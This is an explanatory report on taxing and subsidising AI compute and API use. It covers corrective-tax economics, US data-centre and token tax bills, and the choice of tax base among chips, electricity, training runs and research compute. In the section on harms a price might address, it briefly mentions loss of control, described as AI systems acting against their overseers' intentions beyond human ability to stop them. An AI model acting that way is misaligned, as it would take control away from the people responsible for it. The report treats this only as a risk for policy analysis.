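# Taxes and Subsidies on AI Compute and API Use as Tools for Governing Frontier AI

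## What are taxes and subsidies on AI compute and use meant to do?

Taxes and subsidies on AI change the price of compute, the computing power developers use to build and run AI models, and the price of access to the finished models. A compute tax falls on chips, computing capacity or the amount of computation done, while a token tax falls on the sale of a model's use. A subsidy makes compute or access cheaper for people the government wants to have more of it. Unlike bans and licences, which take the decision away from the developer, a tax lets a developer carry on if it finds the activity worth the extra money. The debate centres on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, which a small number of companies build at very large cost.

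### From a chip to a paid request

The effect of a tax depends on where in the AI business it falls. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the easiest case to follow because it published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public.

The chain starts with chip designers. NVIDIA took in $107.6 billion from its data-centre business in the three months to 25 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, $60.1 billion of that came from the largest cloud companies and the rest from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. The buyers put the chips in data centres, which supply power and cooling, and use the compute themselves or rent it out.

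Anthropic mostly rents its chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that it has promised Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. In some deals, a company created solely for the deal borrows money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The owner liable for a chip tax may therefore be a large cloud company or a financing company with no engineers.

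Next, the developer uses compute to make a model. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A model consists mainly of a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by processing vast amounts of data. For a sense of scale, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, that required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. R&D compute includes the final training run and the experiments and failed runs that come before it. No customer pays for it directly. It produces a file of weights, which anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost.

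Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A customer's software sends requests through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the provider's computers, and the provider bills by the token, a small piece of text or other data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million tokens sent in and $40 per million tokens that the model writes, so a request of 10,000 tokens with a reply of 2,000 costs 16 cents. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, illustrate their proposal with a token tax of 10%, which would add 1.6 cents. Many customers buy instead through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the model's developer. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

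The accounts also give a rough idea of how much Anthropic spends on each activity. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put the cost of serving paying customers at $2.38 billion, and estimated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. These figures cover one developer in a period of very fast growth. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference took most of the world's AI compute, but they were counting web search, translation and other services with billions of users. At a frontier developer, inference can take the smaller share. A tax on tokens sold would apply directly to about a quarter of Anthropic's compute, although it would also affect the revenue that helps pay for the rest.

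### External harm and the corrective tax

Suppose a unit of compute is worth 12 to its buyer and costs 10 to supply. The sale creates a gain of 2, which the buyer and seller divide between them through the price. Suppose also that using the unit does 5 of damage to other people. Economists call this an external harm because neither the buyer nor the seller bears it, so the price leaves it out. The sale still goes ahead, since 12 is more than 10, and society as a whole ends up 3 worse off.

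A tax of 5 per unit adds the damage to the price. A buyer who values the unit at 12 now has to pay at least 15, so they don't buy it. A buyer who values it at 17 still does, and should, because 17 covers the supply cost of 10 and the damage of 5 with 2 to spare. This is called a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who made the argument in 1920. Its appeal is that buyers decide whether a use is worth the price, so officials don't have to judge which uses of compute are worthwhile.

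Officials do need to know the size of the harm, because they can set the tax too low or too high. A tax of 1 raises the first buyer's cost to 11, so the sale still happens and does its damage. A tax of 8 drives away the keener buyer too, and society loses the 2 it would have gained from that sale. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) acknowledge that external costs are often hard to estimate. They are especially hard to estimate for AI, since there is no agreed figure for the damage done by one more FLOP or token.

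The same arithmetic supports subsidies when one buyer's use of compute benefits others. Say a university team values a unit of compute at 8, and its published results are worth 5 to everyone else. The unit is worth 13 in all, but the team won't buy it because it costs 10. A subsidy of 3 lowers the price to 7, so the team buys it. American and British programmes that give academics access to AI compute follow roughly this logic. Other subsidies have little to do with such spillovers. The United States and the European Union have each backed domestic chip manufacturing with about $50 billion, according to Sastry and colleagues, and more chips make compute cheaper for everyone, including frontier developers.

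### The harms that a price might address

Advocates of a price on frontier AI are usually concerned about some mix of five harms. Not all of these harms grow with the quantity of compute or tokens, which matters a good deal for whether a per-unit tax makes sense.

Catastrophic misuse means using a model to do damage on a very large scale, for instance by making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI could lead to new bioweapons and could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control," according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Most of the victims would be neither customers nor shareholders, so the harm is plainly external, but it does not rise steadily with use. A request that helps someone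 make a weapon costs the same per token as a harmless one, and the danger of losing control comes much more from creating a more capable model than from running it one more time. A tax therefore cannot charge each use for the harm it does, and if it reduces these risks, it will probably do so by delaying the next model.

Some people also worry that AI development is going faster than society can adapt. On this view, using the same compute over ten years would do less harm than using it in two. Irwin and colleagues cite Engels' Pause as a precedent, the years from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker in Britain rose quickly while real wages stagnated. Sastry and colleagues say governments could change the overall pace of AI progress by influencing who gets compute, though they disagree among themselves about which such policies are desirable.

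Job loss does not clearly count as an external harm. When a cheaper method undercuts a worker, customers usually gain what the worker loses, so economists treat the loss as a problem of distribution. Faivre and Cen cite an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that AI layoffs are still an external harm. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings on wages, but the staff then spend less, and most of that lost spending would have gone to other firms.

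Strain on power and water comes closest to the textbook case. In Ohio the utility AEP told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Faivre and Cen explain that bills can also rise when data centres use less power than forecast, because the utility has to build for the forecast demand and may, with its regulator's consent, recover the cost from other customers. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A charge on electricity, water or reserved capacity would target this harm better than a charge on compute, because a more efficient chip can do the same computation with less of each.

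### Restraint, revenue and a share of the gains

Taxes on AI compute and use have three aims, and arguments about them often go wrong because people who favour the same tax want different things from it. Some want to correct a harm by changing what developers do. Others want revenue, either for the general budget or for a particular purpose. Faivre and Cen, for example, would like AI companies to fund the inspectors and auditors who oversee them. Still others want to share out the gains from AI, or to replace the payroll and income taxes that are lost when firms employ fewer people. That loss could be large, since about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026).

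However, AI may not worsen the federal budget. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, report projections by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improves the US federal budget in every scenario. Over three decades, it lowers the projected ratio of debt to national income by 39 to 49 percentage points, and the largest reduction comes in the scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to owners of capital. Faster growth more than makes up for the lost payroll tax. Debt still climbs, from 101% of national income today to about 126% at best, and Gordon and Patel conclude that raising taxes on capital income in general would do more good than a special tax on AI.

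They also point out that restraining AI use conflicts with raising revenue. A tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, while a tax that raises a lot of money probably leaves most of the activity in place. To extend the earlier example, suppose there are 80 units of compute, each costing 10 to supply and causing 5 of damage, and that buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 10 and 18. Each additional 1 of tax then deters the buyers of 10 units.

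| Tax per unit | Units bought | Revenue | Damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 400 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 350 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 | 150 |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 50 |

In this example, taxes of 1 and 7 raise the same sum, but a tax of 1 leaves seven eighths of the activity in place and a tax of 7 leaves one eighth. We can therefore learn almost nothing from an AI tax's revenue about whether it slowed anyone down. But the conflict between raising money and reducing use is milder than Gordon and Patel suggest, because every increase up to a rate of 4 does both. Above 4, further increases still reduce use but bring in less money. The harm justifies a rate of 5, but a finance ministry that has come to depend on the money would prefer to stop at 4. How far a tax can serve both aims depends on how strongly real buyers respond to price.

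A compute tax may also lose revenue without restraining developers, since they keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. A tax on windfall profits, meaning profits far above what was needed to attract the investment, avoids the conflict between revenue and restraint because it aims only to raise revenue and in principle leaves investment unchanged. Gordon and Patel doubt that the current US tax system could easily capture such profits, and think any real revenue may be years away.

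### Owning and using, producing and consuming

A government can tax the chips a company owns or the computation it does with them. A tax on ownership might be a fixed amount per chip per year, due even when the chip sits idle. This discourages companies from buying chips, but using the chips more adds no tax, so owners still have good reason to keep them busy. A tax per FLOP makes each additional experiment more expensive. It would do so even for Anthropic, which owes much of its rent for computing capacity regardless of use and so has few other costs that rise when it computes more.

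Taxes on AI use can also treat households and businesses differently. A household that pays for a chatbot is consuming the service, while a software company that pays for the same model is using it to make something else to sell. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only the household, because they think taxes on business inputs pile up along the supply chain and discourage investment. They compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council; the company had no part in the analysis.) Their position is reasonable if the purpose is revenue, but it would do little to slow frontier development, because business customers account for much of the growth. Hindustan Times reported that nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. A token tax limited to final consumers would not apply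 to their use of AI in production.

### From robot taxes to token taxes

These proposals grew partly out of an older argument about robots. In the late 2010s, some legal scholars and economists complained that tax systems favoured machines over people, since labour is taxed at higher rates than capital and employers owe payroll tax on workers but not on the machines that replace them. Irwin and colleagues define a robot tax as one that aims to restore neutrality between workers and machines. Suggested versions included a levy on firms that lay people off through automation and an end to tax deductions for automation investment. The South Korean policy that researchers describe as the first "robot tax" worked through a tax credit for automation investment and put no charge on robots. Sceptics objected that such taxes would be hard to define and administer.

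AI services weakened part of that objection, because providers already meter tokens for billing. Compute had attracted attention for separate reasons, related to safety and oversight. Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can find and count chips, which come from very few manufacturers, far more easily than they can control data, algorithms or trained models. By January 2026 Korinek and Lockwood were assessing compute, token and robot taxes together, and over the year several US senators proposed charges on AI companies or data centres.

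In March, Irwin and colleagues made the fullest case for a token tax. They want governments to collect it in the customer's country, so that countries without an AI industry also receive some of the revenue. But they follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business customers, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the token tax as a kind of robot tax. A firm that dismissed its support staff and bought model access instead would owe nothing under the exemption, although advocates of robot taxes want to influence exactly this kind of decision.

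## Which taxes and subsidies exist today, and which are proposed?

American tax law makes AI compute cheaper. A company that buys chips can deduct their cost from its taxable profits unusually fast, and many states waive sales tax on the equipment or reduce property tax on the building that houses it. Almost all the AI taxes debated in 2026 are still proposals. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), nobody had formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress by mid-May. By the end of August there were at least four bills.

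### The subsidies in force

A company normally deducts the cost of long-lasting equipment from its profits over several years. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct the whole cost in the first year. Congress brought back the 100% deduction for property that companies put into service after 19 January 2025, as the accounting firm BDO explains in *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*.

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 worth of chips and pays the standard 21% federal tax on its profits. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct the whole $100 now, which saves it $21 this year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $4.20 a year, which at 8% interest is worth about $18.10 today. Because bonus depreciation only postpones the tax, the company gains about $2.90, or nearly 3% of the price of the chips.

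*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites an analysis by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, which found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft received the most, $18.7 billion. The institute put Amazon's effective federal tax rate at 1.4% and Alphabet's at 7.9%. But the $75 billion covers everything these companies do, including online shopping and advertising, so only some of it counts as a subsidy to AI.

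Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't yet make a profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax and a faster deduction gains them little right away. They may still benefit if competition pushes cloud companies to pass on their tax savings by charging less to rent chips.

State sales tax exemptions can be worth more than federal bonus depreciation. In a state with a 6% sales tax, exempting servers saves the buyer $6 on a $100 purchase, about twice what bonus depreciation is worth in the example above. The state also loses that revenue permanently, whereas bonus depreciation mostly delays federal revenue.

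Critics on the left and the right doubt that any of this help is necessary. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) puts this year's spending on data centres by the largest cloud companies at roughly $700 billion and calls the federal incentives wasteful. In Maureen Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute also predicts that companies would build without the subsidies. If they are right, ending the subsidies would save public money and barely slow frontier AI. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes special taxes on particular industries, disagree. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, they expect some investment to disappear or move abroad. Yet they estimate that ending bonus depreciation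 for AI data centres would shrink the American economy by less than 0.05% in the long run, which suggests a modest effect on building.

In 2025 the Trump administration also secured 15% of the revenue that Nvidia and AMD earned from selling chips in China, in a deal tied to export licences. SAN's *‘ULTIMATE wealth tax’: Mark Cuban touts Trump’s Nvidia deal, calls out Dems* put the possible yield at up to $3 billion that year, which implies sales of about $20 billion. The share comes out of sales to Chinese customers, so it doesn't make compute more expensive for American developers, whereas a tariff on imported chips used in American data centres would.

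### Proposals to tax data centres

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would withdraw the faster deduction. His bill, U.S. Congress' *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 21 July and would also make operators report their electricity and water use. Lautz and colleagues explain that it would cover any data centre that does at least 20% of its work for AI, unless the building holds one of the two highest ratings under LEED, a certification scheme for energy-efficient buildings. Their central estimate is that the bill would raise $29.9 billion between 2027 and 2036, nearly all of it in the early years. The government would collect an extra $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036, as companies claimed deductions that the bill had delayed.

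Warner's bill would bring in little lasting revenue, but it would raise the cost of chips by about 3% for as long as it remained in force.

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published the broader staff proposal mentioned earlier on 6 August. It would end bonus depreciation for new data centres, along with two tax breaks for property investors. It would also tax data-centre operators' gross receipts (their revenue before costs) at a "low single-digit rate". All but the very largest operators could exclude the share of their equipment that dates from before 2024. Small local operators and ordinary corporate IT departments would owe nothing. The tax would cover services from data centres in space if the customers were American.

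A tax on receipts would miss a company that uses its own data centre, because no sale takes place. Wyden's staff would close this gap with a "deemed minimum", which officials would calculate by adding part of the price of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup. For example, if a developer trains models in its own data centre, the costs that count are $1 billion a year and Congress sets the markup at 10%, the deemed receipts are $1.1 billion. A 3% tax would then take $33 million.

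The staff suggest applying this rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to any data centre where a customer uses more than half the capacity and spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic would probably meet the spending threshold, since its compute bill for half a year was already several times that amount. Wyden's plan is the closest of the current proposals to a tax on R&D compute, because its charge on the operator's deemed receipts applies whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. A token tax doesn't apply to training. If operators passed on the full cost, the receipts tax and the lost deduction together might make a developer's compute about 5% more expensive.

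Other plans would charge for electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for an excise tax on data centres' energy use, with larger centres paying more, in an article her office reprinted as *Warren for TIME* (2026). She named no rate. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a rate in August. Her bill, H.R. 10102, would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres with a capacity above one megawatt, according to Leddy. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed use. The tax on a chip that draws one kilowatt, cooling included, would be one cent an hour. Even the cheaper AI chips usually rent for more than a dollar an hour, so few developers would train a smaller model because of this tax.

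### Proposals to tax tokens and AI companies

On 6 August, House Democrats Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the most detailed token tax proposal, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, H.R. 10044. The bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes (U.S. Congress, 2026). The tax would be the larger of two amounts, which start at 2% of the value of a company's tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services, including some dealings with affiliated companies (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

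A company that sells $10 billion of model access in a year, for tokens with a market value of $10 billion, would pay $300 million, because the revenue measure gives $300 million and the token measure gives $200 million. The token measure determines the payment only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen at a company that gives AI away inside another product, such as a search engine.

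It is not entirely clear which tokens the tax would cover. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, refers to tokens that companies sell, while *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, refers to tokens that they process. Under PRIA's wording, the tax might extend to a developer's use of its own models in research, a growing activity that a tax on sales would miss.

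PRIA explains that both starting rates apply while the U-4 unemployment rate is 5% or lower. U-4 is an official measure that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none, as well as those ordinarily counted as unemployed. Above 5%, formulas in the bill would raise both rates as unemployment rises. The sponsors want the jobs programme to grow when people need it, but the formulas don't account for why people are out of work, so an ordinary recession would also raise the tax on AI.

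Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need a separate rule because there may be no seller to tax. The company that runs the model would pay, but only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. Tax officials would therefore have to determine why a company had installed a model. Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt, and the tax would start a year after the bill became law.

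In May, the billionaire investor Mark Cuban suggested a fixed tax per token. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that he would charge commercial providers less than 50 cents per million tokens and exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. A fixed tax raises the price of cheap models by a larger percentage. At the 50-cent limit, it would add 0.6 cents, or about 4%, to the earlier 12,000-token request that costs 16 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. The same request would cost 1.6 cents on a model with a tenth of the price, and the tax would add 38%. On a model with a fiftieth of the price, the tax would be almost twice the pre-tax price of the request.

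So Cuban's charge would add the smallest percentage to the price of the most capable commercial models and the largest to the price of small ones that nobody regards as dangerous. A tax meant to discourage frontier AI should do the reverse. A percentage tax would at least raise both prices in the same proportion. The 3% tax in the House bill would add about half a cent to the 16-cent request and less to a cheaper one.

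While running for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed a token tax that would charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data", according to Bloomberg Government. The size of the tax depends heavily on what counts as a unit. If a unit is one token, even a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output. If it is a thousand tokens, the same rate comes to 10 cents per million, which most buyers of frontier models would hardly notice. Steyer hasn't specified the fraction. His campaign said the tax would apply to large corporate uses and not to consumers, the opposite of the academic proposals by Korinek and Lockwood and by Irwin and colleagues.

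In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a tax on AI tokens, with 10% of the token bill as an example rate. He says this roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes, so it would also reduce the incentive to replace a worker with software. He would put the money into a protected fund for displaced workers and decide later how to spend it, because nobody yet knows which workers will need help. DuckDuckGo uses AI models itself, so it would bear some of the cost.

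Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known offer to pay. The Decoder reports that he suggested giving the government 3% of any revenue from a language model for redistribution, and admitted that this was not in his economic interest. Andrew Yang, who ran for president promising a basic income, asks in *Tax the Bots* why legislators haven't accepted. According to OnLabor, a labour law blog, Bill Gates and executives of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates joined the calls for a token tax in August, though neither Gates nor the executives have publicly proposed a rate.

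Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would tax large AI companies once, in stock, instead of collecting a yearly payment. It would put half of their shares in a public fund that could pay dividends to Americans. The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. The bill defines AI services to include models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which the Commerce secretary would revise each year.

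The bill's training-compute threshold only helps determine which companies owe the tax, though it makes the bill look like frontier regulation. Once a company has handed over the shares, a larger training run does not increase its tax. The bill could still affect investment by deterring investors who expect a further levy, or by leading a smaller developer to stay just under the threshold.

Proposals from outside the United States are much vaguer. Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that Europe should tax AI but admitted that he didn't know how, according to Bloomberg Government. Around 170 countries already have a value-added tax, a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production and the final consumer pays. Where it covers digital services, households pay it on chatbot subscriptions, while businesses can usually reclaim it. Some countries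 also tax the revenue of large online platforms, but these digital services taxes predate the current AI boom and were designed for advertising and marketplaces.

### What the sponsors want

Most of the American proposals set out what the money is for in more detail than what the tax should do to AI.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Token value or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, whichever yields more; rises with unemployment | Public jobs; less reward for automating |
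| Cuban | Tokens from commercial providers | Under 50 cents per million | Paying down federal debt |
| Weinberg | Token bills | 10% | Support for displaced workers |
| Amodei | Revenue from models | 3% | Redistribution |
| Steyer | Data processed by large AI companies | "Fraction of a cent" per unit | Public wealth fund |
| Gates | Tokens and robots | None given | Slower job loss; retraining |
| Wyden | Data-centre receipts; existing tax breaks | Low single digits | Help for workers and communities |
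| Warner | Equipment in AI data centres | Loss of first-year deduction | Includes disclosure of power and water use |
| Salinas | Data-centre electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands, clean-up, infrastructure |
| Warren | Data-centre energy | None given | Health care, education, jobs |
| Sanders | Ownership of AI companies | 50% of shares, once | Payments to the public |

Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Said He Was 'Crucified' For Backing Crypto Regulation* is the source for Cuban's interest in the federal debt. The other aims come from the sponsors' own statements or from reports of them, and most concern jobs. Sponsors who want to change behaviour mostly want to change how employers behave. According to Fortune (2026), Gates wrote that a tax would "slow the rush away from human labor a little", and he wanted it to spare medical and other clearly beneficial uses. Anthropic gives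 a similar reason in a collection of policy ideas that it doesn't necessarily endorse, saying that taxes on automation might offset the harm rapid automation does to displaced workers.

None of the eleven plans in the table gives catastrophic misuse or loss of control as the reason for the tax. This seems deliberate in at least some cases, because the same people propose other tools for those dangers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei argued for taxing "relevant companies", or raising the tax on capital gains, to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. That week he also wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Warren also calls for regulation against worst-case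 harms such as cyber attacks and treats the tax separately. Ramzanali, whose 34 options range from water fees to a tax on robotaxis, comes a little closer to addressing these dangers when he writes that taxes can discourage speculative investment and check concentrations of power.

Sponsors also have a political reason to promise that their taxes won't slow AI, since the main Republican objection is that they would. Wyden's staff write that their plan will neither end data-centre development nor put American leadership at risk. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI slows it down and sends it elsewhere (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Advocates of slower AI would see the slowdown as a reason for the tax, but no sponsor of a bill has made that argument.

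The bills are unlikely to pass in their present form. Their sponsors are all Democrats except Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, although the Republican senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad". The public is more supportive. In one October survey that Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in the most closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

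## Which activity should be taxed: chips, research, training or use?

The tax base is the quantity a government charges for, such as chips, kilowatt-hours or tokens. If the base doesn't closely match the harm, a developer can cut its tax bill without reducing the harm it causes, while people who cause no harm pay the tax. The size of the mismatch depends partly on how developers divide their compute, because a tax on customers' requests and a tax on experiments fall on different parts of the same company.

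### Where a developer's compute goes

The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, takes a small share of spending on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material written by models. The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese developers that published accounts before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without one model family whose cost is hard to estimate.

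OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Final training runs made up about 7% of that, other research about two thirds, and serving users about a quarter. Later figures don't separate final runs from other research.

| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 74% | About 26% |
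| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 27%, plus free use |

The even split at OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic draw on press reports of $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference. The latest row comes from Anthropic's accounts and includes internal use under research.

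The share of compute used to serve users rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. Paying customers took up to 44% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, so a tax base that covers much of a developer's compute one year may cover far less the next. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it, so outsiders can't follow the split closely.

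### Chips, data centres and electricity

A tax on chips or data-centre capacity covers research, training and use, including what a company does privately. It also covers much computing unrelated to frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-resourced frontier developers at probably under half. A uniform chip tax would therefore probably collect more from everyone else than from those five. Their share may rise, since the biggest developers are adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

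Felipe Calero makes a similar objection to bans on new data centres in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026). These bans would hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as much as general-purpose models. They would also slow the spread of weaker AI, which gives institutions a chance to adjust before stronger systems arrive.

How companies can avoid a chip tax depends on what the government counts. A flat charge per chip encourages companies to buy fewer, faster chips. A sales tax on rented compute misses companies that own their data centres. Wyden's staff would fill that gap with a deemed minimum, and Faivre and Cen suggest charging owners per unit of compute as well. Taxing a chip's rated computing capacity avoids both problems, but the tax can still shrink relative to the work that AI agents do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*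 reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A fixed tax per unit of capacity would thus have fallen by about 43% per unit of agents' work, without anyone trying to avoid it.

Electricity is a good tax base if the aim is to limit strain on the power grid. Virginia's legislators have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Utilities already meter the power, whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Separating AI's electricity use from that of other computing is much harder. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether a search engine's electricity counts as AI-related if its results later help to train a model. If the tax is meant only to protect the grid, this distinction hardly matters, because a kilowatt-hour causes the same strain whether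 or not it is used for AI.

Electricity is a poor tax base for addressing harms from capable models, because a company that switches to chips twice as energy-efficient can do twice the computation for the same tax. More efficient chips are good for the neighbours' power bills, but they don't reduce the risks from the next model.

### Single training runs

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argued for a tax on training runs in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the strongest models. He wanted the tax to rise faster than the size of the run, so that companies would use small models more and build fewer giant ones. Large runs are easier to find than scattered use, and an inspector who finds a model in operation can ask its maker to show that it paid the tax.

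At about the same time, Sammet and Wale devised a formula for a training fee, for a policy competition on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence. The fee rises with the amount of training data and the number of parameters once the two combined pass a threshold. They set the rate so that the fee for a model the size of the one then behind ChatGPT would be $1 billion, which they estimated was 200 times the cost of the training run. The fee for a small model that detects skin cancer from images would be close to zero. To stop companies from training one model on many small batches of data and paying a low fee for each, they would count the data from every earlier stage.

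A fee based on model size can go out of date quickly. Sammet and Wale imagine a $1 trillion fee on a model large enough to be dangerous, followed by a discovery that achieves the same ability with half the parameters. If the fee is proportional to size, it falls to $500 billion, which still nobody can pay. If the fee rises very steeply with size, the same discovery might cut it by a factor of a million. Steep schedules place less of a burden on small models, but they only work if officials know fairly precisely how large a dangerous model has to be.

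A commenter on the proposal doubted its comparison with a carbon tax. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the damage of one, so it makes sense to charge each for a share. Training is different because the first model that can design a new weapon adds far more danger than the tenth.

A tax on final runs also does not cover most of the compute. A developer could keep its runs modest and spend more on experiments, which improve the next run without making it larger. If the threshold is too low, the tax applies to businesses that only adapt an existing model to their own work. Faivre and Cen worry that these firms would stop adapting models and use them off the shelf.

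### Calero's tax on research compute

Calero would charge for all of a company's R&D compute, arguing that most improvements in method come from experiments. Calero isn't sure that slowing AI development is desirable now or ever will be, and would hold the charge in reserve for a future with clear evidence of catastrophic risk, mass unemployment, or AI that speeds up its own development faster than society can adapt.

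The plan taxes a company's R&D compute only above a yearly threshold, which protects small developers. The tax rate rises with each additional unit until the company reaches a hard cap on its yearly total. A separate cap applies to each training run, because restricting research compute takes years to slow progress and a company could otherwise use its whole allowance to train one very large model.

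Suppose, using invented figures, that the threshold is 100 units of compute a year and the cap is 200. The tax is 10% of the cost of each unit between 100 and 150, and 50% of the cost of each unit between 150 and 200. A company that uses 190 units owes tax equal to the cost of 25 units, about 13% of its research compute bill. But its next experiment costs 50% more than the market price, and the company will weigh that 50% when deciding whether to run it.

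A company can raise its cap by getting approval for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the company can manage the risks of advancing faster. An approved case might raise the cap in the example from 200 units to 240, so spending on safety research would let the company do more research of every kind. Calero applies this reward only to the cap, so the company would presumably still pay the top tax rate on the extra units.

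The allowance brings back a problem that Calero hoped to avoid. Part of the case for a general slowdown is that detailed safety rules would be hard to write, because experts disagree so much about what counts as safe enough. Whoever approves a safety case would first have to settle that disagreement, at least for the company in question.

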